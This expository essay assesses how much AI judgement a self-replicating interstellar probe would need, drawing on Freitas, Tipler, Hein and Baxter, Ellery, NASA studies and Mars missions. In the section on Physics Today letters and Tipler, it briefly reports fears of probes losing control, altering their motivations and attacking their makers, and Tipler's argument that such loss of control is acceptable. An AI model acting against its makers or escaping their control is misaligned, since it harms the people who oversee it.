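Hein and Baxter consider the main difficulty for the AI to be adapting the probe's design to the resources of the star system. REPRO's figures give some idea of when that would be necessary. Freitas fixed the new probe's composition in advance, and his factory must process 3,860 kg of ore a second to supply the materials. About two-thirds of this ore, 2,540 kg, is for molybdenum, which makes up less than two parts per million of the rock he assumed.

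Suppose the moon has only half as much molybdenum as expected. The factory then needs two-thirds more ore and two-thirds more refineries. The extra refineries weigh about 39,000 tonnes, which fits within the spare mass, so the computers only have to order more of the equipment they can already build. If the moon has only a tenth of the expected amount, the refineries alone would outweigh the entire planned factory. The computers could look for a richer moon or accept a much longer schedule. Otherwise they would have to design a starship that uses less molybdenum, which is a level 4 task unless the library already holds such a design.

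The sender can do much of this work at home. Freitas suggested designing the probe around elements that the moon is likely to have in abundance, and thought this might cut its mass or its replication time by a factor of ten or more. Hein and Baxter recommend processes that work on many kinds of material. One is sintering, which heats a powder until the grains stick together. It works on a broad range of loose rock, though the parts may be weaker than ones made from a specialized alloy. With a library of several designs and a few such processes, the probe would often only need to choose among them instead of inventing something new.

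Freitas also proposed testing REPRO in the Solar System before sending one to another star. He expected people to balk at a test lasting about a thousand years, but an AI in no hurry might accept one. The test would show which unexpected events happen on at least one moon, and the AI could add a response to each to the library before launch.

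## Why have other authors asked for human-level intelligence, or for less?

Most authors who write about self-replicating probes describe the intelligence required in only a phrase, ranging from "basic AI" to "vast intelligence". The descriptions differ partly because the missions do. A probe that raises children or talks to aliens has more to do than one that only copies itself. Several of these authors also had little reason to look for the minimum intelligence needed.

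### Tipler's empty galaxy

Frank Tipler's 1980 argument is mainly about aliens. He argues that a civilization slightly more advanced than ours could launch a single self-replicating probe, whose descendants would reach every star in the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed. Nobody has found such a probe in the Solar System, so Tipler concludes that no other civilization in the galaxy has launched one, most likely because no other civilization exists there.

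In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) expects that within a century or so we will have programs with "human level intelligence", and computers that can run these programs and copy both the programs and themselves. One such computer would travel in a probe with rockets like today's. The probe would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, where it would make several copies of itself from asteroid material and send them on. Tipler estimates that the probes would reach every star system in the galaxy in 100 million years.

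That time looks too short. A probe that takes 40,000 years to reach the nearest star would take about 700 million years to reach the far side of the galaxy, even without stopping, although the stars' own motion might help to spread the probes. This doesn't weaken his argument much, since the galaxy is many times older than that.

Tipler lists human-level intelligence alongside self-copying, but doesn't say that copying requires it. The jobs that most clearly call for a human-like mind are his reasons for launching the probe, which are to contact any intelligent species it meets, or else to study the whole system and report home. A sender who wants only copies can drop both jobs. The probe still has to fly, mine, build and launch, and do any design work its library doesn't cover. Requiring it to be a universal constructor adds little to this, since a constructor needs something like human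 ability only if it has to write its own descriptions of what to build.

Tipler only had to show that some buildable machine could do the job. Humans already build rockets, so a machine with human ability could presumably learn to do so too, given tools and time. His argument would be stronger if a simpler machine were enough, because more civilizations could have launched one, but he didn't need that. Human-level intelligence is best read as an amount he thought would be enough, not as the minimum.

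The probes' intelligence does matter when Tipler considers whether a species would refuse to launch them for fear of losing control. He replies that the probes are rational beings and that we should regard them as our "mind children", so losing control of them is no worse than losing control of our biological descendants. This argument wouldn't work for a probe with no mind.

### Replies in Physics Today

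Tipler summarized his argument in the magazine Physics Today in April 1981. In March 1982 the magazine printed readers' letters and his reply under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Most of the letters are about cost or what aliens would want, but a few are relevant to how capable the machine has to be.

The astronomer Frank Drake granted that the computer might weigh almost nothing, but he thought the difficulty was in the factory, which must make structural materials from many possible planetary surfaces, "many of which may not even be predictable". The probe must also survey the system as it approaches, decide where to land and change course to get there. Drake used these requirements to argue that the probe would be heavy and expensive, but its control system would also have to meet them. An unpredicted surface might raise the work to level 4.

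Tipler (1982) divided the criticisms into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. On the technical side, he agreed with Drake that planets are too unpredictable, and said that the probe would never land on one. It would stop in the outer part of the system and build from asteroids and comets, which he expected to find around all stars. By choosing this plan before launch, the sender reduces the intelligence the probe needs, because it no longer has to deal with atmospheres or strong gravity and has fewer kinds of ground to prepare for. The probe still has to handle some variety, because asteroids and comets differ in what they contain and how easy they are to mine.

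The physicist Jonathan Katz made a more basic objection. He wrote that no machine anyone knew how to build in 1981 was "at all intelligent", and that none was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. He also pointed out that humans are already self-reproducing machines that can build rockets and computers. He argued that Tipler would have proposed sending humans if he thought they could colonize the galaxy, and asked what evidence there was that an artificial machine could do better.

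This seems wrong about Tipler's reasons. As the biologist Leonard Ornstein noted in the same issue, Tipler chose machines because humans are fragile and costly to keep alive, not because they aren't clever enough. But Katz's comparison does show a problem with the phrase "human-level". One competent person on an asteroid, even with a perfect library, couldn't build a starship without a lot of equipment and a very long time. Katz said much the same about the space colonies that the physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed. A big enough colony could sustain and reproduce itself, but nobody knew how small it could be, and Katz guessed that the minimum was a thousand times larger than O'Neill might guess. "Human-level" describes the ability of one mind, but not how many such minds the work would need at once, or how much of a colony's size is needed for manual labor rather than thinking.

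Two other letters describe ways the probes could go wrong. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford worried that copying errors and cosmic rays would change the machines' motivations, and that one might return to attack its home planet. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj expected the probes to start consuming each other, since a finished probe is a rich and convenient source of raw material. A probe could do this without having any motivations, just by losing the code that stops it from treating other probes as ore. Benford's scenario requires a machine that can form and pursue a new plan against its makers, so it applies mostly to intelligent probes.

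The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman discussed the dangers in 1983. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, associates them with the view that aliens would not develop self-replicating machines out of fear of the consequences. He answers that the machines are too useful for every civilization to give them up. Besides his answer about mind children, Tipler argues that radio has the same problem, because nobody can predict what a species will do with the information in a signal. This part of the debate is about whether anyone would launch such probes and has little bearing on how intelligent they would need to be.

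### Explorers, Philosophers and Founders

Hein and Baxter made the most systematic attempt to match intelligence to mission. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, they mean an AI that does a broad range of mental tasks about as well as humans or better. They distinguish four types of probe:

- An Explorer carries out a science mission defined before launch, in a system whose properties are already known. It can make spare parts to stored designs. Daedalus is one of their examples.
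- A Philosopher plans its own research in unexplored surroundings, forms hypotheses about what it finds and tests them. It makes limited use of local resources, for instance to build smaller probes or replicas of itself.
- A Founder uses local resources on a large scale, to build a habitat for humans or even to alter a whole planet.
- An Ambassador handles first contact with an extraterrestrial intelligence.

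To compare them, Hein and Baxter borrow a measure called pragmatic general intelligence from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Leaving out the time over which the agent acts, it is

Π = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) V(μ, g).

V is the reward, from 0 to 1, that an agent can expect when it pursues goal g in environment μ. The sum runs over all environments and goals, and the weights ν and γ reflect which ones the comparison covers. In their example, an agent that earns 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total, 0.4, as an agent that earns 0.4 on one goal and nothing on the other.

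An Explorer could run on techniques that existed in 2018, such as image recognition trained before launch. Its score falls towards zero as its surroundings become less like the ones it was trained on. A workshop lets it do more things but doesn't remove this limit, because the designers still fix the list of possible actions in advance. A Philosopher can add to that list. In von Neumann's terms, an Explorer's workshop builds the machine that an instruction describes, while a Philosopher also writes new instructions. This difference is close to the one between level 3 and level 4.

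Hein and Baxter discuss self-replication under the Philosopher. They point out that the probe would have to adapt the design to local materials, and that mining and building simple trusses should soon be possible but is much harder in a largely unknown place. Complex products also behave in unexpected ways, and these problems take "improvisation and creativity to resolve".

These reasons are plausible, but none of them is about copying itself. An Explorer makes parts from a stored set of designs, and the definition allows that set to include every part of the Explorer. If the workshop could make all of those parts from what it finds at the site, the Explorer would be a replicator without designing anything. So the case for ranking replication higher depends on how often the stored designs don't suit the site, which Hein and Baxter don't estimate.

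They rank the Founder equal to or above the Philosopher. A Founder has more goals, and mistakes in a habitat can kill the people living there. In the seedship version, where the probe carries frozen embryos or genetic data, it also has to raise the first generation of children without adult help. These are good reasons to want a broad and reliable mind, but they arise from supporting colonists, not from replication.

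It isn't clear whether a probe that only makes copies of itself is a Philosopher or a Founder. Hein and Baxter assign replicas to the Philosopher in their definitions, but in their list of tasks, only the Founder identifies and processes resources, designs, builds and tests. The classification matters because they conclude that most missions don't need AGI, since narrow but very capable AI could do the individual tasks, but they name the Founder as a case that would need general abilities.

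The measure doesn't show how much intelligence a probe needs either. It adds up rewards over many goals, so a probe that replicates very well and does nothing else can score lower than one that is mediocre at several jobs. It also sets no minimum score for a probe to be capable enough. Hein and Baxter use it to rank the probes, and their ranking of Founder and Philosopher follows mostly from their assumption that the Founder's goals include nearly all of the Philosopher's.

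### A probe that brings its own chips

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) asked how much of itself a small probe could copy with technology they expected to be available soon. They judged that the AI of the time couldn't run a factory like REPRO, with its many independent plants, and treated this as the first constraint on the design.

The other constraints mostly follow from the limit on AI. Without better AI, the operation has to be small enough to manage from Earth. A small operation needs a process that can make many kinds of part, so the design uses 3D printing with a clay of metal powder and binder. The parts have to be simple enough to print, and the probe has to avoid strong gravity, which leaves asteroids as the source of material. Asteroids contain too little uranium and thorium to be a good source of nuclear fuel, so the probe runs on sunlight and has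 to stay in the Solar System.

Borgue and Hein's probe has a mass of about 70 kg, not counting the spare components it carries for its copies. It makes its mechanical parts, such as brackets, antenna structures and most of the mining gear. The arm that scoops up asteroid material also assembles these parts. The probe brings its chips, sensors, solar cells and optical parts from Earth. About 47 kg of each copy comes from the asteroid and 23 kg from storage, which they round to 70% replication.

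This lowers the required intelligence in three ways. Operators on Earth handle some functions, including part of the navigation. The probe doesn't have to make or troubleshoot its most delicate parts. It also uses one main process instead of coordinating dozens. Light lag rules out relying on operators on Earth at another star, but using one main process would help anywhere.

The second option, bringing the chips, works at another star but only for a while. If an interstellar version used the same 23 kg of stored parts per copy and each probe made two copies, ten rounds would produce 2,046 copies, and the first probe would have to carry about 47 tonnes of parts. Twenty rounds would require about 48,000 tonnes. A sender with a limited target could accept this, but one that wants to keep spreading must eventually let the probe make its own electronics.

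Borgue and Hein say that REPRO-sized replication needs something like AGI. They cite Hein and Baxter for this, although that paper is more cautious. They also apply the claim to navigation, landing and attitude control (keeping the spacecraft pointed in the right direction). The claim is hard to accept for attitude control, at least, because their own design handles it with ordinary sensors and thrusters, and it is a standard example of feedback, at level 2. The claim is more reasonable for running the whole factory, but they don't break that work into tasks or say which ones a narrower system couldn't do.

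### Ellery's fixed program

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is developing 3D-printed motors and electronics for self-replicating machines, and thinks self-replicating probes are imminent. He asks for a "high degree of onboard intelligence", including image processing, planning and decision-making, and more creative abilities such as learning and forming hypotheses. He says a self-replicating probe especially needs autonomy because it has to adapt to different star systems.

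Some of the intelligence Ellery asks for is for science. He wants the probe to search for signs of life and interpret them, which a probe that only copied itself could skip. But he also says that adapting to surprises "implies learning and/or evolutionary capacity", and that would apply to mining as much as to research.

A page later he proposes to prevent learning. He argues that a machine could replicate out of control only if it could inspect and redesign itself and write its own programs. The designers can block this by storing its control system, a mixture of neural networks and explicit rules, in read-only form. Error-correcting codes would keep the program the same from one generation to the next.

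The two proposals are closer than they look. A read-only program can still plan, because its output depends on the readings it receives, just as a chess program can play a new game without changing its code. Explicit rules can also reduce the need to learn. Ellery gives the example of a robot arm moved from Earth to zero gravity. Its control equations keep the same form and need only small changes to a few numbers, whereas a neural network would need complete retraining. So a fixed program could cover much of level 3, and perhaps some searches for new methods, but it would have trouble when its rules are wrong for the site.

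Identical copying would also preserve any such gap. Ellery calculates that if each probe makes two copies and keeps working, 24 generations give 424 billion probes, about enough for the whole galaxy. But he assumes each flight lasts about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so 24 flights would cover only 240 light-years. Reaching the far side of the galaxy would take about 7,500 flights. Stronger codes could probably protect the program through that many copies, though they would use some memory, but a mistake in the original would also reach every descendant. Ellery expects the sender to broadcast improved designs, so the read-only store would need a secure way to accept them.

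*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues similarly. It calls large self-replicating probes feasible "within immediate human capacities" and relies on exact copying to stop errors from building up. Neither claim shows how much judgement the copying requires.

### The positions compared

Authors who model how probes spread often specify only the result they need. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) requires an AI system that can replicate itself with the resources of most star systems, but states that any description of it is largely conjecture. It favours a collection of different robots over a single bacterium-like machine. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration* (2013) requires an exact copy made "under full automation", and suggests that probes capable of extensive self-repair might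 not be far from self-replication.

Others set the level very high. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) considers civilizations at least a thousand years ahead of ours and gives their probes "vast intelligence", which reflects what such civilizations could build rather than what the job requires. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) includes intelligence in its definition of "colonization", so a mindless replicator that filled the galaxy wouldn't count as having colonized it.

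The table also includes Freitas's requirement and Armstrong and Sandberg's description of his design.

| Author or work | Mission | Level demanded | Argued for or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas (1980) | Explore and replicate | Computers at least ten times more complicated than those of Daedalus | Assumed |
| Tipler | Replicate, make contact, study each system | Human-level | Assumed |
| *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* | Explore the galaxy for a very advanced civilization | "Vast intelligence" | Assumed |
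| *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* | Explore and replicate | Enough to replicate from local resources | Assumed |
| Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) | Replicate, as in REPRO | "Basic AI" | Assumed |
| *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration* | Explore and replicate | Full automation | Assumed |
| *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* | Colonize with AI | Intelligence as well as replication | True by definition |
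| Hein and Baxter: Explorer | Carry out a planned science mission | AI techniques of 2018 | Argued |
| Hein and Baxter: Philosopher | Do original science, perhaps replicate | Learning and design of new equipment | Argued for science, less fully for replication |
| Hein and Baxter: Founder | Build habitats, perhaps raise colonists | General abilities | Argued, from the number of tasks and the danger to people |
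| Hein and Baxter: Ambassador | Talk to aliens | Advanced language and social skills | Argued |
| Borgue and Hein: small probe | Copy 70% of itself in the Solar System | Some autonomy, with help from Earth | Argued, from available technology |
| Borgue and Hein: large factory | Replicate fully, as in REPRO | Something like AGI | Mostly by citing earlier work |
| Ellery | Explore and replicate | High autonomy, but with a program that cannot change | Partly argued |

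## How much judgement does finding and mining raw material take?

Many of the probes described so far do science as well as copy themselves, which makes their search for raw material look harder than it has to be. To find material for a copy, a probe only has to determine which elements the ground contains, how much of each there is, and whether it can land and dig there. It doesn't have to work out how the rocks formed or what they reveal about the planet's past, as a geologist would.

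NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been looking for signs of ancient life on Mars since 2021, illustrates some of the difference between exploring for science and prospecting. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports that in August 2026 the rover was about 200 metres short of the record for distance driven on another world. It could have covered those 200 metres in a single drive, but took two months because it stopped to grind into ancient outcrops and study them. A prospecting rover could have tested the outcrops for the elements on its list and driven on.

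### From orbit to the first load of ore

Most of the steps in prospecting and mining are routine if the ground is roughly what the designers expected.

| Step | What the machine does | Level | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a body | Compares moons and asteroids by size, orbit and composition | 3 | No body meets the stored criteria |
| Land | Measures its height and speed and corrects its engines | 2 (3 if it also picks the spot) | The surface is too soft or too rough |
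| Sample | Drills at set points and analyses the material | 1 or 2 | The drill can't bring up a sample |
| Judge the ore | Compares the result with a stored threshold | 1 | The ore is poor everywhere |
| Dig | Adjusts its force and speed to the resistance | 2 | The tool stops making progress |
| Notice a mismatch | Compares its progress with a forecast | 1 | It has no sensor for the thing that went wrong |
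| Explain the mismatch and respond | Tests possible causes, then picks another tool or site | 3 | No known tool works, which makes it level 4 |

To judge the ore, the probe has to weigh the site it has against sites it hasn't seen. The sender can do most of this weighing in advance, so the task takes less intelligence than it may seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that a site needs a whole number of years of digging, from one to ten, to supply the seed's first metal, that each number is equally likely, and that testing another site takes three months. At a site that needs three years, one more test has a one in ten chance of saving two years and a one in ten chance of saving one year. The average saving is 0.3 years, slightly more than the 0.25 years the test takes, so the probe should try another site. At a site that needs two years, the average saving is only 0.1 years, so it should start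 digging.

The probe therefore needs only one stored rule, to accept any site that needs two years or less. It would test five sites on average and spend 2.75 years on testing and digging, compared with 5.75 years if it always took the first site. But the rule depends on the sender's guess about the moon. If the best ore there needs four years, the probe will keep testing sites forever unless a second rule makes it settle for the best site so far after, say, twenty tests.

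### What Mars rovers decide for themselves

Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer a rover with a joystick, so the rovers are a reasonable test of how well a machine can cross unfamiliar ground by itself. By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 km. More than 90% of its journey has relied on autonomous driving, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the rover and runs it for NASA. Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record* gives a figure of about 5% for the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

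The driving software scans the ground up to 15 metres ahead, compares the height of the ground under each wheel and picks a path around obstacles. In June 2025 the rover covered 411.7 metres in one day this way. This is level 3 planning, but it is narrow because the software plans only where to steer.

For a long time, the main limit on these drives was error in the rover's estimate of its position. The rover estimates its movement from successive pictures, and over a long drive the errors could add up to as much as 35 metres. If it calculated that it might be too close to a hazard, it stopped and waited for people to find its position on a map, which could take a day or more. Its longest autonomous drive was 699.9 metres over three days, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*. Since February 2026, the rover has been able to match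 its panoramas to a stored map made from orbit. This takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, the matching program found the right position every time.

People still choose where the rover goes, plan each day's activities, mark areas to avoid and set the safety limits. After the rover met dense boulder fields and steep slopes, the team ran thousands of simulations and changed those limits, for instance by letting it tilt up to 24 degrees. When the new positioning program gave answers that were off by a millimetre, the team traced the error to about 25 damaged bits in the computer's memory and found a way to isolate them.

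In both cases, people diagnosed the problem once, and the rover can now follow the resulting routine, as a probe could follow one stored in its library.

According to NASA, Anthropic's generative AI model Claude planned the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover in December 2025, one of 210 metres on 8 December and one of 246 metres on 10 December. Waypoints are the fixed points along a route where the rover takes up new instructions. Human planners normally choose them and usually put them no more than 100 metres apart. Claude worked from orbital images and slope data, and engineers checked its commands on a virtual copy of the rover before sending them.

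NASA describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, for example, photographs from the ground that the model hadn't seen showed the engineers the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Anthropic has an interest in making the test sound successful, so its mention of corrections is probably reliable.

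The drives are good evidence that software can plan a route across mapped ground. They are weaker evidence that a probe could do the same, because the model ran on Earth and drew on JPL's data and experience from years of driving the rover. A probe could carry a larger computer than Perseverance's and map a moon from orbit, but all its stored experience would come from other places.

### InSight's heat probe

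NASA's InSight lander, which reached Mars in November 2018, carried a 40-centimetre tube nicknamed the mole, designed to hammer itself 3 to 5 metres into the soil and measure the heat coming out of the planet. A motor compressed a spring, which then drove a hammer towards the tip. Each blow also pushed the casing backwards with a force of about 5 newtons, and the design relied on friction from loose sand against its sides to hold it in place.

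*The InSight-HP3 Mole on Mars* (Spohn, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the crust at InSight's site was about 20 centimetres thick. The soil stood in steep walls around a pit instead of flowing back around the mole, so the mole had too little grip and bounced in place. Its designers had good reason to expect loose sand, because orbital measurements of how the surface warms and cools showed no sign of a hard crust, and earlier landers had found crusts only a few centimetres thick.

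| When | What the engineers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2019 | Hammered for four hours, then for five | The tip stopped about 33 cm down |
| March–August 2019 | Took pictures, listened with the seismometer and lifted away the mole's support structure | They found the pit |
| October 2019 | Pressed the scoop of the lander's arm against the mole's side | It sank about 5 cm |
| Late October 2019 | Pressed on the soil next to the mole | It backed out by about 18 cm |
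| November–December 2019 | Pressed against its side again | It regained most of the lost depth |
| January 2020 | Pressed on its side from above only | It backed out by 5 cm |
| January–September 2020 | Pushed on its top | The top ended up 2 cm below the surface |
| October 2020–January 2021 | Packed soil around it and hammered 500 more times | No progress |

After more than 22 months, the mole's tip was 37 centimetres deep. The mole had made about 12,000 strokes in only about 12 hours of hammering. Much of the rest of the time went into working out what to do next and positioning the arm.

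The problem was easy to notice. Based on tests on Earth, the team expected the mole to reach 70 centimetres within half an hour, and it hadn't done so after four hours. But it was programmed to hammer until it reached that depth or ran out of time, and its main depth gauge only worked once the tip was 54 centimetres down. With a better gauge, a level 1 rule could have stopped it much sooner. Spohn and colleagues think the long hammering sessions may have made things worse.

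Finding the cause took almost eight months. The engineers first suspected gravel or a stone. By the time they had exposed the mole, they had narrowed the cause to either something blocking it or soil that wasn't gripping it. They could do nothing about a stone, so they tried adding friction with the scoop. The mole then sank 5 centimetres, which ruled out a stone too big to get past. A machine with a list of possible causes and a model of the mole could in principle have chosen the same test, so the diagnosis is level 3.

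The team's response is closer to level 4. The arm was meant to place instruments on the ground, and the team had to invent ways to hold down the mole, a hammering probe, with it. They also made a mistake that an on-site planner could easily make. Their analysis suggested that pressing on the nearby soil would transfer enough force to the mole, but the mole came out of the ground instead.

If a probe at Barnard's Star exchanged messages with home for each of the eight rows in the table, it would spend more than 90 years waiting for replies about a single stuck digger. It would therefore need to do at least the diagnosis itself.

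It is less clear that the probe would also need to invent. The people working on the mole had human-level intelligence, copies of the equipment to test and nearly two years, and they still failed. They lacked suitable hardware more than ideas. Spohn and colleagues recommend a heavier and more powerful hammer mechanism, better measurement of progress, and possibly a motorized boom that pushes on the mole until soil can hold it. If the lander had carried these, dealing with the crust might have required only feedback or choosing the right tool.

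The designers might have added some of them before launch. In tests on Earth, the mole had struggled in one type of sharp-edged sand, but the team stopped using that sand for most tests because no evidence from Mars suggested that the soil there was similar. They also believed they had too little time and money for a redesign that would work reliably in sticky, high-friction soil. A sender with centuries to prepare would have time for the redesign, but would still have to guess which unlikely soils to prepare for.

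### Easy ground and repeated attempts

InSight had one mole and couldn't move. A replicator could carry several diggers and abandon a bad site. If 30% of the spots on a moon are suitable for digging and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. The probe doesn't have to understand why any attempt failed. This suggests that mining rarely requires level 4, as long as the sender can accept a delay or the occasional loss of a probe.

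The sender can improve the odds further by choosing common targets, as Tipler did with asteroids and comets. Ellery counts around 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids in our main belt as candidates in a search for alien artefacts. If other systems have similar belts, a probe that fails at one asteroid has thousands of others to try.

Small bodies are easier to land on than planets but not easier to dig in. Holding the mole down by weight alone would take about 1.5 kg on Mars and nearly 80 kg on the small moon in Freitas's design. Diggers there would need anchors or something to push against. The sender can foresee this and design for it, but a surface too loose to hold anchors would stop every digger that relies on them.

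Repeated attempts also help less when they all fail for the same reason. Suppose a thick crust covers the whole surface of 70% of moons and is absent from the rest. Ten holes on one moon then give only a 30% chance of success, the same as one hole. The probe has to try ten different moons to get back to a 97% chance, which takes far more time and fuel, but it can still follow the simple rule of leaving a moon after three failed holes.

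Moving to another site is easiest before the factory has grown. Scaled by mass, Freitas's seed would have to process about 430 tonnes of ore a day, and the finished factory would need nearly 800 times as much. If the ore runs out after a century, the factory can't simply take off and land somewhere else. By then it would have much more information about the moon than the seed did, and it could open a second mine before the first one fails, but this takes planning at level 3.

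The probe would carry a faulty digger to every moon it tried, and if the flaw were in the stored design, replacement diggers would have it too. Before leaving a moon, the probe therefore has to find out whether the problem is the ground or the digger. InSight's engineers faced the same question and concluded from pictures, seismometer recordings and other data that the mole was healthy. A probe might use a simpler test, such as running the digger in a bin of material that it has dug successfully before. If the digger fails there too, the probe should repair it instead of looking for another moon.

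## How much judgement does building a full copy take?

Once the diggers deliver ore, the probe has to turn it into every part of another probe. Machines on Earth already do most of the individual steps, such as melting, casting, cutting and bolting. But a factory at another star can't order the parts it doesn't make, as factories on Earth do. A factory that can make everything except one kind of seal may never finish the copy.

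### Every part and every tool

A replicator with full closure supplies all its own materials, parts, energy and information. It must make the tools that make its other parts, and its power plants must also supply the energy to build more power plants.

*Feasibility*, the engineering part of NASA's 1980 summer study, also requires the factory to make enough of each part and to make them fast enough.

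Parts closure is hard to reach because tools consist of parts too. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for each kind add r further kinds on average. The full list then contains

1,000 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − r)

kinds of part. This is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Two NASA engineers argued that some set of machines must have a finite list, because existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and one tool can often make several of them. That is correct, but the list could still be as long as the parts catalogue of the whole world's industry. The study team wrote that the smallest size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

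Finding a closed design may take a great deal of intelligence, but the sender can do most of the work before launch. The team compares everything the factory needs with everything it can make, adds machines to fill the gaps, and repeats the comparison because the new machines have needs of their own.

The sender can't fully settle materials closure in advance, because it depends on the ground as well as the design. For each element, the factory must process

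R = O / (E × I)

tonnes of ground per tonne of product. O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the ground, and E is the fraction that the refinery recovers. If the refinery takes all the elements from the same ground, the one with the highest R determines how much the factory has to dig.

For lunar soil, the team calculated an R of 2,984 with the 84 elements in REPRO, Freitas's interstellar design, but only 45 with a factory designed around 18 elements. Either factory could get more than 90% of its mass from at most 14 tonnes of soil per tonne of product. Nearly all the digging in the 84-element design is therefore for a few rare elements, and a shortage of any of them could cause the same kind of trouble as a shortage of molybdenum.

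### Why 99% isn't enough

The NASA team thought that a lunar factory might work best if it made 90–95% of its own mass (90–95% closure) and imported the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". Earlier studies had estimated that 90–96% closure was possible for space factories that make other products but don't copy themselves.

A National Space Society list for a proposed space factory shows what the vitamins might be. The factory would take about 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and 4,900 tons, about 3% of the total, from Earth. Parts for power converters and for klystrons, vacuum tubes that produce microwaves, make up 86% of the material from Earth.

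A figure like 97% sounds close to complete, but it would be far too low for REPRO. Its factory has a mass of 346,000 tonnes and grows from a seed of 443 tonnes. At 99% closure, the factory needs

0.01 × 346,000 = 3,460 tonnes

of imported parts, about eight times the mass of the seed. For the imports to weigh no more than the seed, they can make up at most

443 / 346,000 = 0.128%

of the factory, so closure has to be above about 99.87%. Even then, the imports would take up the whole seed and leave no room for the machines that are supposed to do the work. If the seed could spare a tenth of its mass for imports, closure would have to reach 99.987%.

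These figures cover only the factory. The factory also has to build a new probe, which weighs 560,000 tonnes without fuel. At 99% closure, this would require another 5,600 tonnes of imports. The new probe then needs a stock of vitamins for the factory it will build.

Closure by mass can also be high when an essential material is missing. The space factory's imports include 21 tons of dopants, about 0.014% of its input. These trace elements give silicon the electrical properties needed in solar cells and chips. A factory that could make everything except dopants would have more than 99.98% closure by mass, but without a supply of dopants its solar cells would not work. *Are self replicating machines feasible* accordingly treats near-100% closure of matter, energy and information as the most critical requirement for self-replication.

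### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study outlined a factory that would grow from a 100-ton seed on the Moon. The seed would take a working year to unpack into a disc 120 metres across, then make 100 tons of its own components each year, enough for a second seed. REPRO's factory would take about 52 years to double.

The lunar factory grows faster partly because it avoids rare elements and so has much less soil to process. But the team also chose the one-year figure at the start, much as Freitas chose 500 years, and then checked whether the machines might fit. Their estimates for the seed's machines, which they called crude, total between 63 and 146 tonnes.

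The growth rate also depends on how well the machines work together. After ten working years, there are 512 units if each builds only its own copy, but 12,367 if all the units always cooperate on the next copy, because each new unit starts helping sooner. Cooperation on this scale takes a lot of scheduling, which is level 3 work, though a sender in no hurry could do without most of the scheduling.

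The seed first makes its surroundings more predictable. An orbiter maps the landing area at one-metre resolution, and the robots choose the exact site after landing. They set up radio beacons that each machine uses to find its position. They level the ground, and five paving robots melt the soil into flat slabs of basalt. The beacons and paving robots weigh 13 tonnes, a large share of the seed, but they give the other robots a level floor and known positions, so those robots can do most of their hauling and assembly with stored instructions and feedback.

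Storage depots also reduce the judgement required. If a refinery stops, the workshops can keep using stored metal while the computers look for the fault. Ellery suggests eliminating warehouses by making each part just before the factory needs it. That saves mass, but one undiagnosed fault can then stop the whole factory sooner.

In *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems*, the NASA engineer Georg von Tiesenhausen (1982) divided the factory's control into three systems. The first regulates the factory's internal processes, and the second monitors its surroundings. The third, which he called intelligent, makes decisions in situations nobody programmed for. He considered it optional, but thought it might be necessary in especially chaotic environments. He wrote that a fixed program could in theory run everything in a completely known and unchanging environment.

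This is the clearest case in the NASA work for a replicator with little intelligence, though it leaves open how well known the environment has to be. Von Tiesenhausen's ideal roughly describes a paved floor but not the ore arriving at its edge. He also expected ordinary regulation to be more complex than any artificial system yet conceived, so a factory without the third system could still be very hard to design.

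NASA's *Space Exploration*, a chapter about a robot mission to Saturn's moon Titan, named learning and forming hypotheses as two abilities that the AI of 1980 lacked. The Titan explorer needed them because it had to develop and test scientific theories on its own. The factory chapter includes no such requirement. Its computers have to deploy the factory, schedule its work and respond to emergencies, and the chapter treats their size as within the reach of existing or foreseeable technology. They need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) to operate the seed and 272 billion (34 gigabytes) to describe it. An ordinary laptop can hold all of this today, but the amount of storage doesn't show whether a program can work out why a refinery has stopped.

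The team could leave that question partly open because people would be close by. They considered having workers on Earth operate the machines directly, having the factory's computer handle routine work under human supervision, or even having people live in the factory. *Conclusions and Recommendations* proposes starting with remote operation and moving to full automation in steps. *Realization* recommends a first site near Earth so that people can intervene. At another star, the probe would have to do all this work itself because signals from Earth would take years to arrive.

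### Motors and circuits from a printer

Electronics are the hardest parts to leave out and among the hardest to make. A chip plant needs very pure materials, extremely fine patterns and hundreds of steps in the right order. If a chip takes 500 steps and each step ruins 1% of the chips, fewer than 1% survive, compared with about 61% if each step ruins only 0.1%. The plant therefore has to find and remove small faults that would hardly matter when casting metal.

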